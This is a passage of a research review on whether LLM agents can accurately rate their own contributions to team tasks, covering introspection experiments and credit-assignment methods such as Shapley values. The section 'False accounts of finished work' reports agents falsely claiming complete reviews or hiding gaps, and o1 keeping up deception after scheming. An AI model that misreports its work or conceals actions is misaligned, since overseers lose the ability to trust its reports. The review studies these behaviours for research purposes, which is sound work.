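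The agents may not have known how well they did, either. None of the published prompts include feedback on whether an answer was correct, but the researchers don't publish the interview prompt. Agreement would have been one of the few signs of success an agent in a flat team could see, and it looks much the same whether the team's answer is right or wrong.

One result is slight evidence that the ratings did follow success. Agents with personas rated their team's performance lower in both structures, and the researchers report that accuracy also fell, by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 in hierarchical ones. Ratings fell more in flat teams too. But a persona changes the text the agent reads, which could lower its rating directly, and the accuracy figures are doubtful. Elsewhere in the appendix, single-leader teams became more accurate with personas on all four datasets. Another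 table marks every persona effect as significant, including one with a t of −0.25, which is far too small to be significant at any sample size.

Two of the paper's examples also hint that agents' ratings of themselves can be accurate. In a hierarchical team's run on the revolving-door question, Agent 3 kept choosing the department store while the other two subordinates favored the bank. In an example of a hierarchical team's self-assessment, all four agents rate the team's performance 4. Three of them also rate their own contribution 4, but Agent 3 rates its own 3. If both examples come from the same run, the agent that held out for the wrong answer gave itself the lowest rating. But the researchers don't link the two examples, and a single low rating would fall on that agent by chance one time in four.

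Researchers could run a much better test without comparing team structures. They could record each agent's rating of the team after every question, then compare the average ratings after right and wrong answers. If the averages were the same, the ratings would contain little information about success.

### Who was overconfident?

The abstract describes agents as overconfident about their team's performance. This is plausible for the teams. The three kinds of post in the Implicit Hate sample were equally common, so random guessing would get about 33% right, and hierarchical teams running on DeepSeek got 32%. If those agents were as confident before the task as agents were in general, they were clearly too confident. But the paper doesn't break the ratings down by dataset, so readers can't check this. It is also hard to tell how much success would justify a rating of 4 or 5, because the rating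 isn't a probability.

The fall in ratings after the task doesn't show overconfidence either, because if agents started out too confident, their lower ratings afterwards may have been more accurate.

Muralidharan and colleagues don't establish that individual agents are overconfident about their contributions, because they report no measure of what each agent contributed. Their accuracy scores are for whole teams, so the scores can't show which agents earned their ratings. An agent that copies a teammate's correct answer may be on a successful team, but it has little basis for giving itself a 5.

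The researchers had material for a rough check. For flat teams, they could have reported how often each agent was right in the opening round, before it saw its teammates' answers. They could also have recounted the votes without each agent, a simple form of leave-one-out contribution. They link to a repository of their code and data, so another researcher might be able to run these checks if it includes individual answers and the matching ratings.

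When discussing their study's limitations, Muralidharan and colleagues call the ratings "coarse-grained approximations" of the agents' ability to monitor their own thinking. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they credit diversity with "more reflective, self-aware collaboration," although the evidence consists of differences of a few tenths of a point on a 5-point scale, in both directions.

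### GPT-4o as an outside judge

The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate 2,500 of the teams' conversations, a role known as an LLM judge. It read each full transcript and scored from 1 to 5 how well the agents understood one another, how well they coordinated, how strong their reasoning was, how coherent the conversation was and how convincing the final answer was.

Three annotators rated 200 conversations to see whether these scores resembled human ones. They used the first 50 to refine the scoring rules and rated the remaining 150 independently. Their scores matched exactly 33% of the time and fell within one point of each other 58.3% of the time. If these figures count pairs of annotators, they are unimpressive, because two people picking scores at random would match 20% of the time and fall within one point 52% of the time.

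GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with the annotators' averages. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The judge therefore agreed with people to some extent, but the people were an unreliable standard. Agachan and colleagues had the same problem with newer models. Their five judges agreed only weakly on absolute scores, and their two human raters disagreed about which kind of team wrote better reports. The researchers could still compare two reports about the same laptop by counting hedging words, which doesn't depend on any judge.

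GPT-4o rated flat teams higher than hierarchical ones on every measure. The average score for mutual understanding was 3.34 for flat teams and 2.73 for hierarchical ones, but for coordination the gap was only 2.50 to 2.42. The transcripts showed which teams had a leader, and some of GPT-4o's explanations cited the hierarchy itself as a problem, so its scores may partly reflect a general tendency to treat hierarchy as bad for teamwork.

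The main text misreports some of the judge's results too. It swaps the average reasoning score with the average coherence score. It also claims that personas helped flat teams on every measure and made little difference to hierarchical ones. But in the appendix, personas raised the flat teams' scores by less than 0.1 and the hierarchical teams' scores by 0.35 to 0.84.

The scoring guide defines a 3 as a conversation without teamwork. GPT-4o therefore rated coordination in both structures as worse than no teamwork, and the flat teams' reasoning, at 3.02, as about what an agent would have managed alone. The flat team in the paper's example gave itself only 5s. This suggests that the agents' ratings were too generous, but the researchers don't report a comparison of the agents' and GPT-4o's scores for the same conversations. Even that comparison couldn't show whether an agent overrated its own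 contribution, because GPT-4o scored each conversation as a whole.

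## How wording, context and memory change the answers

An agent can rate the same transcript differently if a researcher changes the order of the answer options. Most measurements of such effects come from opinion and personality surveys, in which the models had no team or task. They measure how much a model's answer depends on the question, not what any agent contributed.

### The question and the scale

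Suppose a questionnaire asks "How well did you contribute?" and 5 means "very well." If the researcher reverses the scale so that 1 means "very well," an agent that answered 5 should now answer 1. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) includes two versions of a question about religion, with "Very important" as option 1 in one and option 4 in the other. A model that tends to pick low numbers, or whichever option comes first, will give inconsistent answers to the two versions.

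The lean can be large. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of its survey samples and converted every answer to a range from 0 to 1. The averages for the two versions differed by about 0.20, equivalent to 0.8 of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. None of the persona effects that Muralidharan and colleagues measured after the task reached half a point. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* suggests that its model, with about 3.5 billion parameters, may have been too small to do better, but the agents in Muralidharan's teams were only about twice that size.

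In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), three open models matched human opinion surveys much less closely on two-point scales than on scales with four or more points. For a small set of three-option questions, some orderings of the options seemed to determine two of the models' answers almost regardless of the question.

People tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a habit survey designers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish. In English, unlike people, the models leaned toward "no." *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction depends on the model: some strongly favored "yes" and others "no." An agent that strongly favors "no" might deny both that it helped the team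 and that it held the team back. If a team mixes models, differences in their ratings could come entirely from differences in this bias.

Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), researchers varied how many personality questions they asked a model, and GPT-4's answers shifted toward the desirable end by 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4 is an old model, but *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada and Furukawa, 2026) found consistently large effects in nine others. The researchers had the models play invented people with known personality profiles and measured how far the answers strayed from those profiles. Asking the models to choose between two equally flattering statements substantially reduced the effect while still recovering most of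 each profile.

A team questionnaire could use the same idea by making an agent choose between "I found the key fact" and "I caught a teammate's mistake." The answer would show what kind of work the agent claims but not how much, because an agent that did neither would still have to pick one.

Assigned personas change agents' answers more easily than their work. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), personas moved models' descriptions of their own traits in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior in tasks. The self-described traits did not reliably predict behavior either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result and attributes part of the mismatch to questions about broad personality traits, which predict specific choices poorly even in people. It recommends narrow questions about a behavior chosen in advance. By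 that standard, "Did you check your teammate's arithmetic?" is a better question than "Are you a supportive teammate?" Personas may therefore have changed the ratings in Muralidharan and colleagues' study without changing the teamwork.

### Chance, missing records and known results

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation between answers, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that some remains in practice. To measure how repeatable a rating is, a researcher has to keep the transcript fixed and ask again. Rerunning the whole task also changes the teamwork, so a new rating may differ for that reason.

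The transcript is often incomplete by the time the agent answers. Software that drops the oldest messages to save space can delete the round in which an agent found the decisive fact. That agent may then rate itself low, which is reasonable given what it can still read.

An agent's summary of its work can leave out most of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with their action logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log, judged by the types of action and how often each occurred. Short reports suit developers, few of whom want to hear about every file an agent opened, but an agent that has only such summaries of its teammates' work lacks most of the evidence it would need to rate them.

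The same study found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more, especially when the departure was large. A teammate who relied on the report might credit the agent with steps it had announced and then dropped. The researchers also tried to count false claims, but their automatic judge disagreed with hand coding so often that they drew no conclusion from the count. These results concern coding agents' reports of their actions, not ratings of contribution.

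An agent that knows the result can also infer from it how well the team worked together. Barry Staw demonstrated this with people in 1975 by telling groups of students, at random, that they had done well or badly on a financial task. The groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion and better communication. VirT-Lab's rating questions include reminders of the outcome, which could lead agents to make the same inference. Researchers do not seem to have published a test that gives teams of agents identical transcripts and false results, although it would take few resources to run.

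### Does an agent know more than a reader of its transcript?

An agent's answers could be worth having even when a full transcript exists if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that an outsider cannot get from the transcript. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave the best-known early evidence that models can have such access. They asked models to predict features of replies they had not yet written, such as the second character. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behavior. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time.

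The models needed training to do this. Without it, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The "Are you sure?" test is the closest to a team discussion, where an agent has to decide whether to give way to a teammate.

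A model may also predict its own behavior better than other models do only because they differ from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open models that had no special training. They asked each model which of two sentences was grammatical and compared its replies with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. Once they accounted for how similar two models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

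In a second study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high," whatever the setting. In a follow-up test, models judging their own sentences did no better than other models reading the same sentences, and neither did better than guessing.

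Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for success, measured by whether an answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, they trained two large models to predict, from a test question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen, an unrelated model, predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

The evidence is more favorable when the question is why a model answered as it did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

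(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from outside models that had made the same decision helped less, even when the outside model was stronger, which is evidence for some self-knowledge. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped.

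Agents' explanations also leave out some of what influenced them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models used hints researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A teammate's answer works much like a planted hint, so an agent that copied it may still describe the choice as its own reasoning.

All of these tests rely on what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, directly changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He first recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a word such as "dust." He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern while the model read that question and replied. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1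 noticed and named the word about 20% of the time. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to questioning an agent after a task. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread," into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the answer depended on activations that a reader of the transcript could not see. But the second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had inserted the word. And an agent that answers from a summary of its run can no longer draw on the activations from the run itself.

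Researchers who followed up in 2026 mostly disputed how to interpret the models' ability to notice injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the result in large open models, which could often tell that something was wrong but not what it was. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words like "apple." Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt instead told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classed these as injections too. When given "someone manipulated the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are available only inside Anthropic.

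*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examined how hard such a task is. The researchers disturbed a model's internal processing of one of nine numbered sentences, and the model had to say which one. The fully trained model was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at one layer and 37.7% when it was at another. Early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple classifier reading its activations found the sentence 98.3% of the time. Even on a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. A model could therefore pass this test by detecting an obvious trace of the disturbance, without any general ability to inspect itself, though Rubin and colleagues did not establish that the model uses the trace their classifier found.

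Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that models have no privileged access to their own processing, but their access is patchy and often needs training to bring out. None of the experiments covers an agent's contribution to its team, and introspection may be the wrong way to judge it. Whether the team would have failed without an agent depends on what its teammates would have done, which isn't a fact about the agent's own processing. An agent with good access to itself could at best report something narrower, such as whether a teammate's message changed its vote.

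### False accounts of finished work

Agents also get much simpler facts wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. The files fit comfortably within what the models could read, and a file counted as reviewed if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap in its final account.

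The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete. It admitted this in 25 and falsely claimed full coverage in the other 36. Grok 4.6 rarely claimed full coverage falsely, but in 54 runs it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had accessed every file, so a person who trusted the claim would also have overestimated the quality of the work.

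Developers also see agents claim actions they had not performed outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of trouble with agents, and 679 of them (10.3%) describe such a claim. That is a share of complaints, not of all agent runs. Companies now track the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing and risks. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models, which report scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them.

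That last failure is an error about teammates and may involve no concealment. If a helper wrongly reports that it read every file, the lead agent may repeat the claim in good faith, as far as that phrase applies to a model. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition and compare the account only with the record.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran experiments in December 2024 that come closer to showing concealment. It gave models a goal and chances to pursue it secretly, without their developers' knowledge, then questioned them about what they had done. After scheming, OpenAI's o1 continued the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. However, o1 had a misdeed to hide, whereas the agents in the file reviews had no instruction or pressure to hide anything.

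To tell the two apart in a team, a researcher would have to establish that the agent had access to the true information when it answered, and then vary the consequences of an honest answer. If the agent admits skipping a file when nothing depends on it, but denies it when an admission would get it removed from the team, forgetting is a poor explanation. If it makes the same false claim either way, the cause could be a missing record or a habit of reporting success.

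### Six checks on a rating

The ratings in this table are invented. An agent in a flat team rates its own contribution from 1 to 5. It answers the original question ten times, with an average rating of 4.4, and then answers each changed version ten times.

| Check | Invented result | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Answers range from 3 to 5 | Random variation in single answers |
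| Reverse the scale | 3.6 after conversion | A lean toward certain numbers or positions |
| Reword as "My work made little difference" | 1.8, which converts to 4.2 | A habit of agreeing or disagreeing |
| Swap the agents' names throughout | 4.3 | A preference for a name or number |
| Hide the team's result | 3.5 | Reasoning backward from success |
| Put the question to a non-participant | 4.3 | Whether taking part changes the rating |

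Repeating the question comes first because it shows how large a difference must be to stand out from chance variation. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, an average of ten has a standard error of 0.7/√10, or about 0.22, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.31. Chance could easily produce the changes of 0.1 and 0.2, but it is unlikely to produce the drops of 0.8 for the reversed scale and 0.9 for the hidden result.

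This invented agent's rating of 4.4 was therefore partly due to the scale's direction and partly due to knowing that the team had won. Averaging the ratings from the two scale directions gives 4.0 and removes a simple lean toward high numbers. The effect of knowing the result is harder to correct for. If the question is how well the agent argued, the lower rating, given with the result hidden, is probably the better one. But an agent asked how much it contributed to a success needs to know whether the team succeeded.

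A researcher who swaps agents' names has to do so everywhere, including in role descriptions and in messages where one agent addresses another, or the transcript will make no sense. The swap should leave each agent's messages and role otherwise unchanged. When sharing credit, agents may also favor work that the transcript labels as their own.

The non-participant control is the most informative check and the easiest to do badly. It works best with two outside readers. A fresh copy of the agent's own model reads the text without the "you" label, which shows how much the label matters. A different model reads the same text to test for privileged access, as in the temperature experiment by Song and colleagues. This second model should be about as capable as the agent's, because a stronger reader may do better on ability alone. When Xiao and colleagues let their models see the answers, Qwen,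 the stronger of the two, predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

Similar averages are not enough to conclude that an agent has no special knowledge. The agent's and outsider's average ratings in the table differ by only 0.1, but the two could still disagree about which runs went well. The researcher has to compare both sets of ratings, run by run, with an independent measure. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a further problem, from research on predicting correct answers. Two models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so an outside model can predict well by judging what it would find hard itself. This can hide any private knowledge the first model has. Researchers should therefore look most closely at runs where the outside model would have answered differently from the agent.

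## Measuring what each agent actually contributed

Researchers can independently measure an agent's contribution in several ways, but these methods measure different things. The two most common give different results even for a simple vote among three agents.

### Sharing out a vote

Write v(S) for the result that a set of agents S would achieve. For a question with an answer key, v(S) is the chance that the set's answer is right. Leave-one-out contribution compares the full team, N, with the same team minus agent i:

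leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

For the Shapley value, imagine that the agents join an empty team one at a time. Each changes the result by some amount when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible joining order. For a team of n agents,

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that excludes agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i.

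The three agents in the revolving-door run each chose the bank before seeing one another's answers, so a researcher can keep those votes fixed and recount them for smaller teams. In this example, a team that chooses the bank scores 1 and a team with no agents scores 0. If any one agent leaves, the other two still choose the bank, so each agent's leave-one-out contribution is 0. In the Shapley calculation, the first agent to join raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other two don't change it. Each agent joins first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

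Now suppose that agents A and B are right and C is wrong. The team still wins. Without A, B and C tie and the result drops to 0.5, so A's leave-one-out contribution is 0.5, and so is B's. Removing C changes nothing, which gives C a 0. For the Shapley value, all six orders matter:

| Joining order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
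| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 7/12 | 7/12 | −1/6 |

C gets a negative value because a correct agent is certain to win alone but not when paired with C. Leave-one-out doesn't show this because it only measures the effect of removing an agent from the full team, where A and B outvote C.

A self-rating of 5 out of 5 in the unanimous vote is therefore wrong by leave-one-out but easy to defend under the Shapley value, which gives each agent an equal share of a complete success. The two measures conflict more sharply when A is right and B and C outvote it with the same wrong answer. The team is still wrong without A, so A's leave-one-out contribution is 0, but the Shapley values are 1/2 for A and −1/4 each for B and C.

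*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a proposal for training teams of agents, calls the Shapley value's allocation fair because agents that contribute equally get equal credit, agents with no impact get nothing, and the credits add up to the team's result. Leave-one-out contributions need not add up to the team's result. They total 0 in the unanimous vote, 1 when only C is wrong, and −1 when A is outvoted.

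The Shapley value depends on what an empty team is worth. The revolving-door question had five options, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. If the empty team is worth 0.2 instead of 0, only 0.8 remains to share, and each agent in the unanimous vote gets about 0.27. Their leave-one-out contributions don't change. A researcher should therefore fix the empty team's value in advance and choose the measure that matches the question put to the agents. "Would the team have failed without you?" is about leave-one-out contribution, and "What share of the credit is yours?" is closer to the Shapley value.

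The same arithmetic works when agents pool findings instead of voting. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) has groups of agents look for contradictions in a collection of documents. In its worked example, two members report the same true contradiction and another makes only wrong claims. Rewarding members for their own success gives the first two full credit each for one finding, and rewarding everyone for the team's result gives the third as much credit as the others. The Shapley value splits the credit for the shared finding between the two agents that reported it and counts each wrong claim against the agent that made it.

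A test that measures an agent's contribution by removing it from the team has to remove everything the agent did. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents compete to be chosen for a task and also sit on a jury that scores the candidates. When the agents had no memory of earlier tasks, the largest one had the highest Shapley value on every type of task, even where a smaller agent was chosen more often, because it also contributed through the jury. That agent would underrate itself if it counted only the tasks it had solved.

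### Why deleting an agent can mislead

An exact Shapley value requires a result for every possible team. Three agents can form 7 non-empty teams, five can form 31 and ten can form 1,023. If each agent's vote stays the same whatever the team, the votes are easy to recount for each one, but agents that talk to one another may answer differently in a smaller team. Each smaller team then has to do the task again, as Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) point out in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*.

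A method that takes less computation is to delete one agent's message from a finished run and rerun only what came after it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with this when later agents would have read the deleted message. In one of the paper's teams, which solves math problems, a Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor uses it to work out a solution, and a Verifier checks the solution and gives the final answer. Deleting the Reasoner's plan leaves a gap in the Actor's prompt, which never happens in a normal run. The gap might throw the Actor off, or the Actor might write a good plan of its own. The result therefore depends on how the Actor handles a missing plan as well as on how good the deleted one was. Repeating the test makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this dependence on the Actor.

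Chen and colleagues tried this on 150 math problems. On the 52 where the Reasoner's message most clearly mattered, deleting it raised or lowered the success rate by an average of 20 percentage points. The team did worse without the plan on some problems and better on others, so the average net loss was only 2 points. Some of these changes are sampling noise, because each estimate comes from only a few runs.

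### Replaying a run from a fixed point

Chen and colleagues propose another method, C3, which keeps everything before the message being assessed unchanged. The agent writes several alternative messages from the same context, and the rest of the team finishes the run several times from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others.

Suppose the Reasoner writes four plans and the team finishes the problem four times from each. The first plan leads to three correct answers, and the others lead to two, one and none. The first plan's average is 0.75 and the average for the other three is 0.25, so its credit is 0.5. That estimate is still rough. If σ² is the variance of the results from a single plan, n the number of plans and c the number of runs from each, the variance of the credit is

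σ²/c + σ²/(c(n − 1))

For these invented results, the standard error is about 0.26.

The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions, if the record before the message contains everything that could affect the rest of the run. This includes tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next, all of which the replay has to restore. The replay can instead redraw a component that is truly random, but this adds noise. If the run depends on something hidden, such as a website that has since changed, the estimates may be biased. The alternatives and their continuations must also be independent of one another, and the researcher has to choose the number of continuations without looking at the results.

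Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a Reasoner and an Actor running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At each of a set of points in the runs, they used C3 to rank four alternative messages, then compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per message. With only four continuations, C3's rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical limit. A separate model trained to predict a message's value from its text reached only 0.29. The test covered only the contributions of single messages.

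The rankings became much less repeatable in longer chains. The researchers split the continuations in half and compared the rankings from each half. For the opening message, the two halves correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.16 with three agents and 0.01 with ten. This was mainly because the alternatives differed less in value, though the noise also grew somewhat. The ten-agent chain opens with a Reader that restates the problem, and one restatement is usually about as good as another. The ranking of these restatements is therefore almost entirely noise, and an agent's ratings can't match it.

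C3 also cannot show which agent was most valuable to the team, and this matters a great deal for questionnaires. It compares an agent's message with others that the same agent could have written, so every agent's credit averages zero over its possible messages. A planner that writes an excellent plan every time gets credit close to zero. C3 can still show on which problems an agent did better or worse than usual. Leave-one-out comes closer to measuring an agent's value to the team, and what Chen and colleagues call its bias is the value of having the agent there at all.

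The compute needed depends on where the message comes in the run. Four alternatives with four continuations each require 16 partial runs, which are short if the message is near the end of the chain and nearly full-length if it is at the start.

### Tracing content through a finished run

Researchers can also estimate each agent's contribution without rerunning the task. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use a language model to trace each point-earning part of the final answer back through the transcript. The model classifies each piece of content by whether an agent introduced it, passed it on, or derived it from something earlier. An algorithm then uses these links to work out which sets of agents would have been enough to produce each part, and divides the points using the Shapley value.

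One of their examples has five agents. A supplies a background fact, B supplies the key evidence, C rephrases B's evidence, D summarizes the material from A and B, and E uses B's evidence to write the answer. The transcript seems to show two routes to the answer, one through B and E and another through B, C and E. But B and E were enough on their own, so the algorithm discards the longer route. B and E each get half the credit, and the other three get none.

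In the unanimous vote, any one agent was enough to produce the right answer, so content tracing would also give each agent 1/3. With A and B right and C wrong, tracing the right answer would give A and B half each and C nothing, instead of 7/12, 7/12 and −1/6. C would get nothing because the method tracks where the successful content came from, and C's vote against it doesn't appear in the answer. The method can give negative points when the scoring rules penalize something in the answer.

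Jiang and colleagues tested several measures against exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Kendall correlation, like Spearman, measures how well two rankings agree, based on how many pairs of items are in the same order in both.

| Method | Kendall correlation with Shapley | Total error | Average model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 0.00 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
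| LLM judge giving overall scores | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Content tracing | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

This was a favorable test for content tracing. The three agents worked on separate parts of each question and never talked, and a program combined their answers, so the design met the conditions under which content tracing should equal the Shapley value. The researchers also excluded scoring items on which their judge's verdicts conflicted between runs.

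In more complicated workflows, they had no true contributions to compare with, so they planted errors in each agent's output and measured how far the team's score fell. The drops had an average rank correlation with the traced contributions of 0.868 for medium and strong errors and 0.612 for weak ones. The two measures can differ for good reason, because an agent that adds little content but controls what happens next can still ruin the result.

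The method assumes that a language model can tell when two passages mean the same thing and where an idea came from. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that there is one correct map of a transcript, though they report that different models' maps led to similar shares of credit. The method may also be unreliable for checking self-reports, because an agent's rating is probably only a summary of the transcript. The rating and the traced contribution would then both be a language model's reading of the same text, and they could agree because both models overrate the same confident but useless message. Removal and replay avoid this problem when an answer key decides the result.

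### Scores from a language model judge

The simplest option is to have an LLM judge score how much each agent contributed to the final answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues do this when agents communicate or when another model combines their answers. When the agents work separately and a formula combines their answers, they calculate Shapley values instead. The judge receives the question, the final answer, each agent's output and the discussion log, which can show who changed their answer after reading a teammate's message. The agents never see the scores, so they can't adjust their behavior to raise them.

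The system uses the scores to decide how much to trust each agent on later questions. The team gets a reward between −1 and 1 for its answer, and each agent's credibility changes as follows:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

In this system, "contribution" means influence on the answer, whether good or bad. An agent that talks its team into a wrong answer gets a high contribution score and a negative reward, so it loses credibility quickly. An agent asked "How well did you contribute?" would normally think the question was about how much it helped, so its self-rating could differ widely from its contribution score even if both were accurate.

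Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the system on teams of five in which three agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Accuracy was usually 5 to 26 percentage points higher than in the same arrangement without credibility scores, though one comparison showed a loss of 7 points and another a gain of 51. These results measure the teams' success, but they suggest that the scores were good enough to pick out saboteurs, which is much easier than ranking three honest agents that all did reasonable work. The judge in Jiang and colleagues' comparison had a task closer to ranking honest agents, and it agreed with the Shapley values less well than leave-one-out did.

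A judge is also the measure most likely to share the agents' biases, especially if it runs on the same model. It is useful as the non-participant control described earlier, but it is weak as ground truth.

### Comparing agents' ratings with the measures

No published study seems to have compared agents' ratings of their own contribution with leave-one-out or Shapley values. The closest results concern other kinds of report or other outcomes.

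*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 agents score their own answers and one another's. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it found a correlation of 0.904 between the agents' accuracy and their average scores from peers, and 0.538 between their accuracy and their scores for themselves. With only 12 agents, the second correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results concern which agents give correct answers in general, not what any of them added to a team.

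*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (2023) comes closer to measuring contribution. It calculates an importance score for each agent from the ratings that agents give one another's answers during the task. It checks these scores against Shapley values for three randomly chosen teams of three, and describes them as a promising substitute. But none of the agents reports on its own contribution after the task.

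The natural way to run the missing comparison is to rank each team's members by self-rating and again by measured contribution, then average the correlation between the two rankings over many teams. Pooling everyone's ratings instead could produce a correlation that only reflects team success. Suppose every agent on a successful team gives itself 5 and every agent on a failed team gives itself 2. Average Shapley values are also higher on the successful teams, because there is more credit to divide. The pooled ratings would then correlate with contribution even if no agent could tell which members did the work.

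Two random rankings of three agents match perfectly one time in six, so a match in a single team of three is very weak evidence that the agents' self-ratings are accurate. Rankings can't be compared if all three agents rate themselves 5, or if they all contributed equally, as in the unanimous vote. Researchers should report how many teams they left out because of ties, since the remaining results cover only teams whose agents differed in both self-ratings and contributions.

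Noise in the contribution measure also limits how strongly self-reports can correlate with it. As a rule of thumb, the highest correlation that can be expected, even from a perfect report, is the square root of the correlation between two repeats of the measure. If two references correlate at 0.73, the ceiling is about 0.85. A self-report that reached 0.6 against such a reference would therefore be closer to the maximum than it appears.

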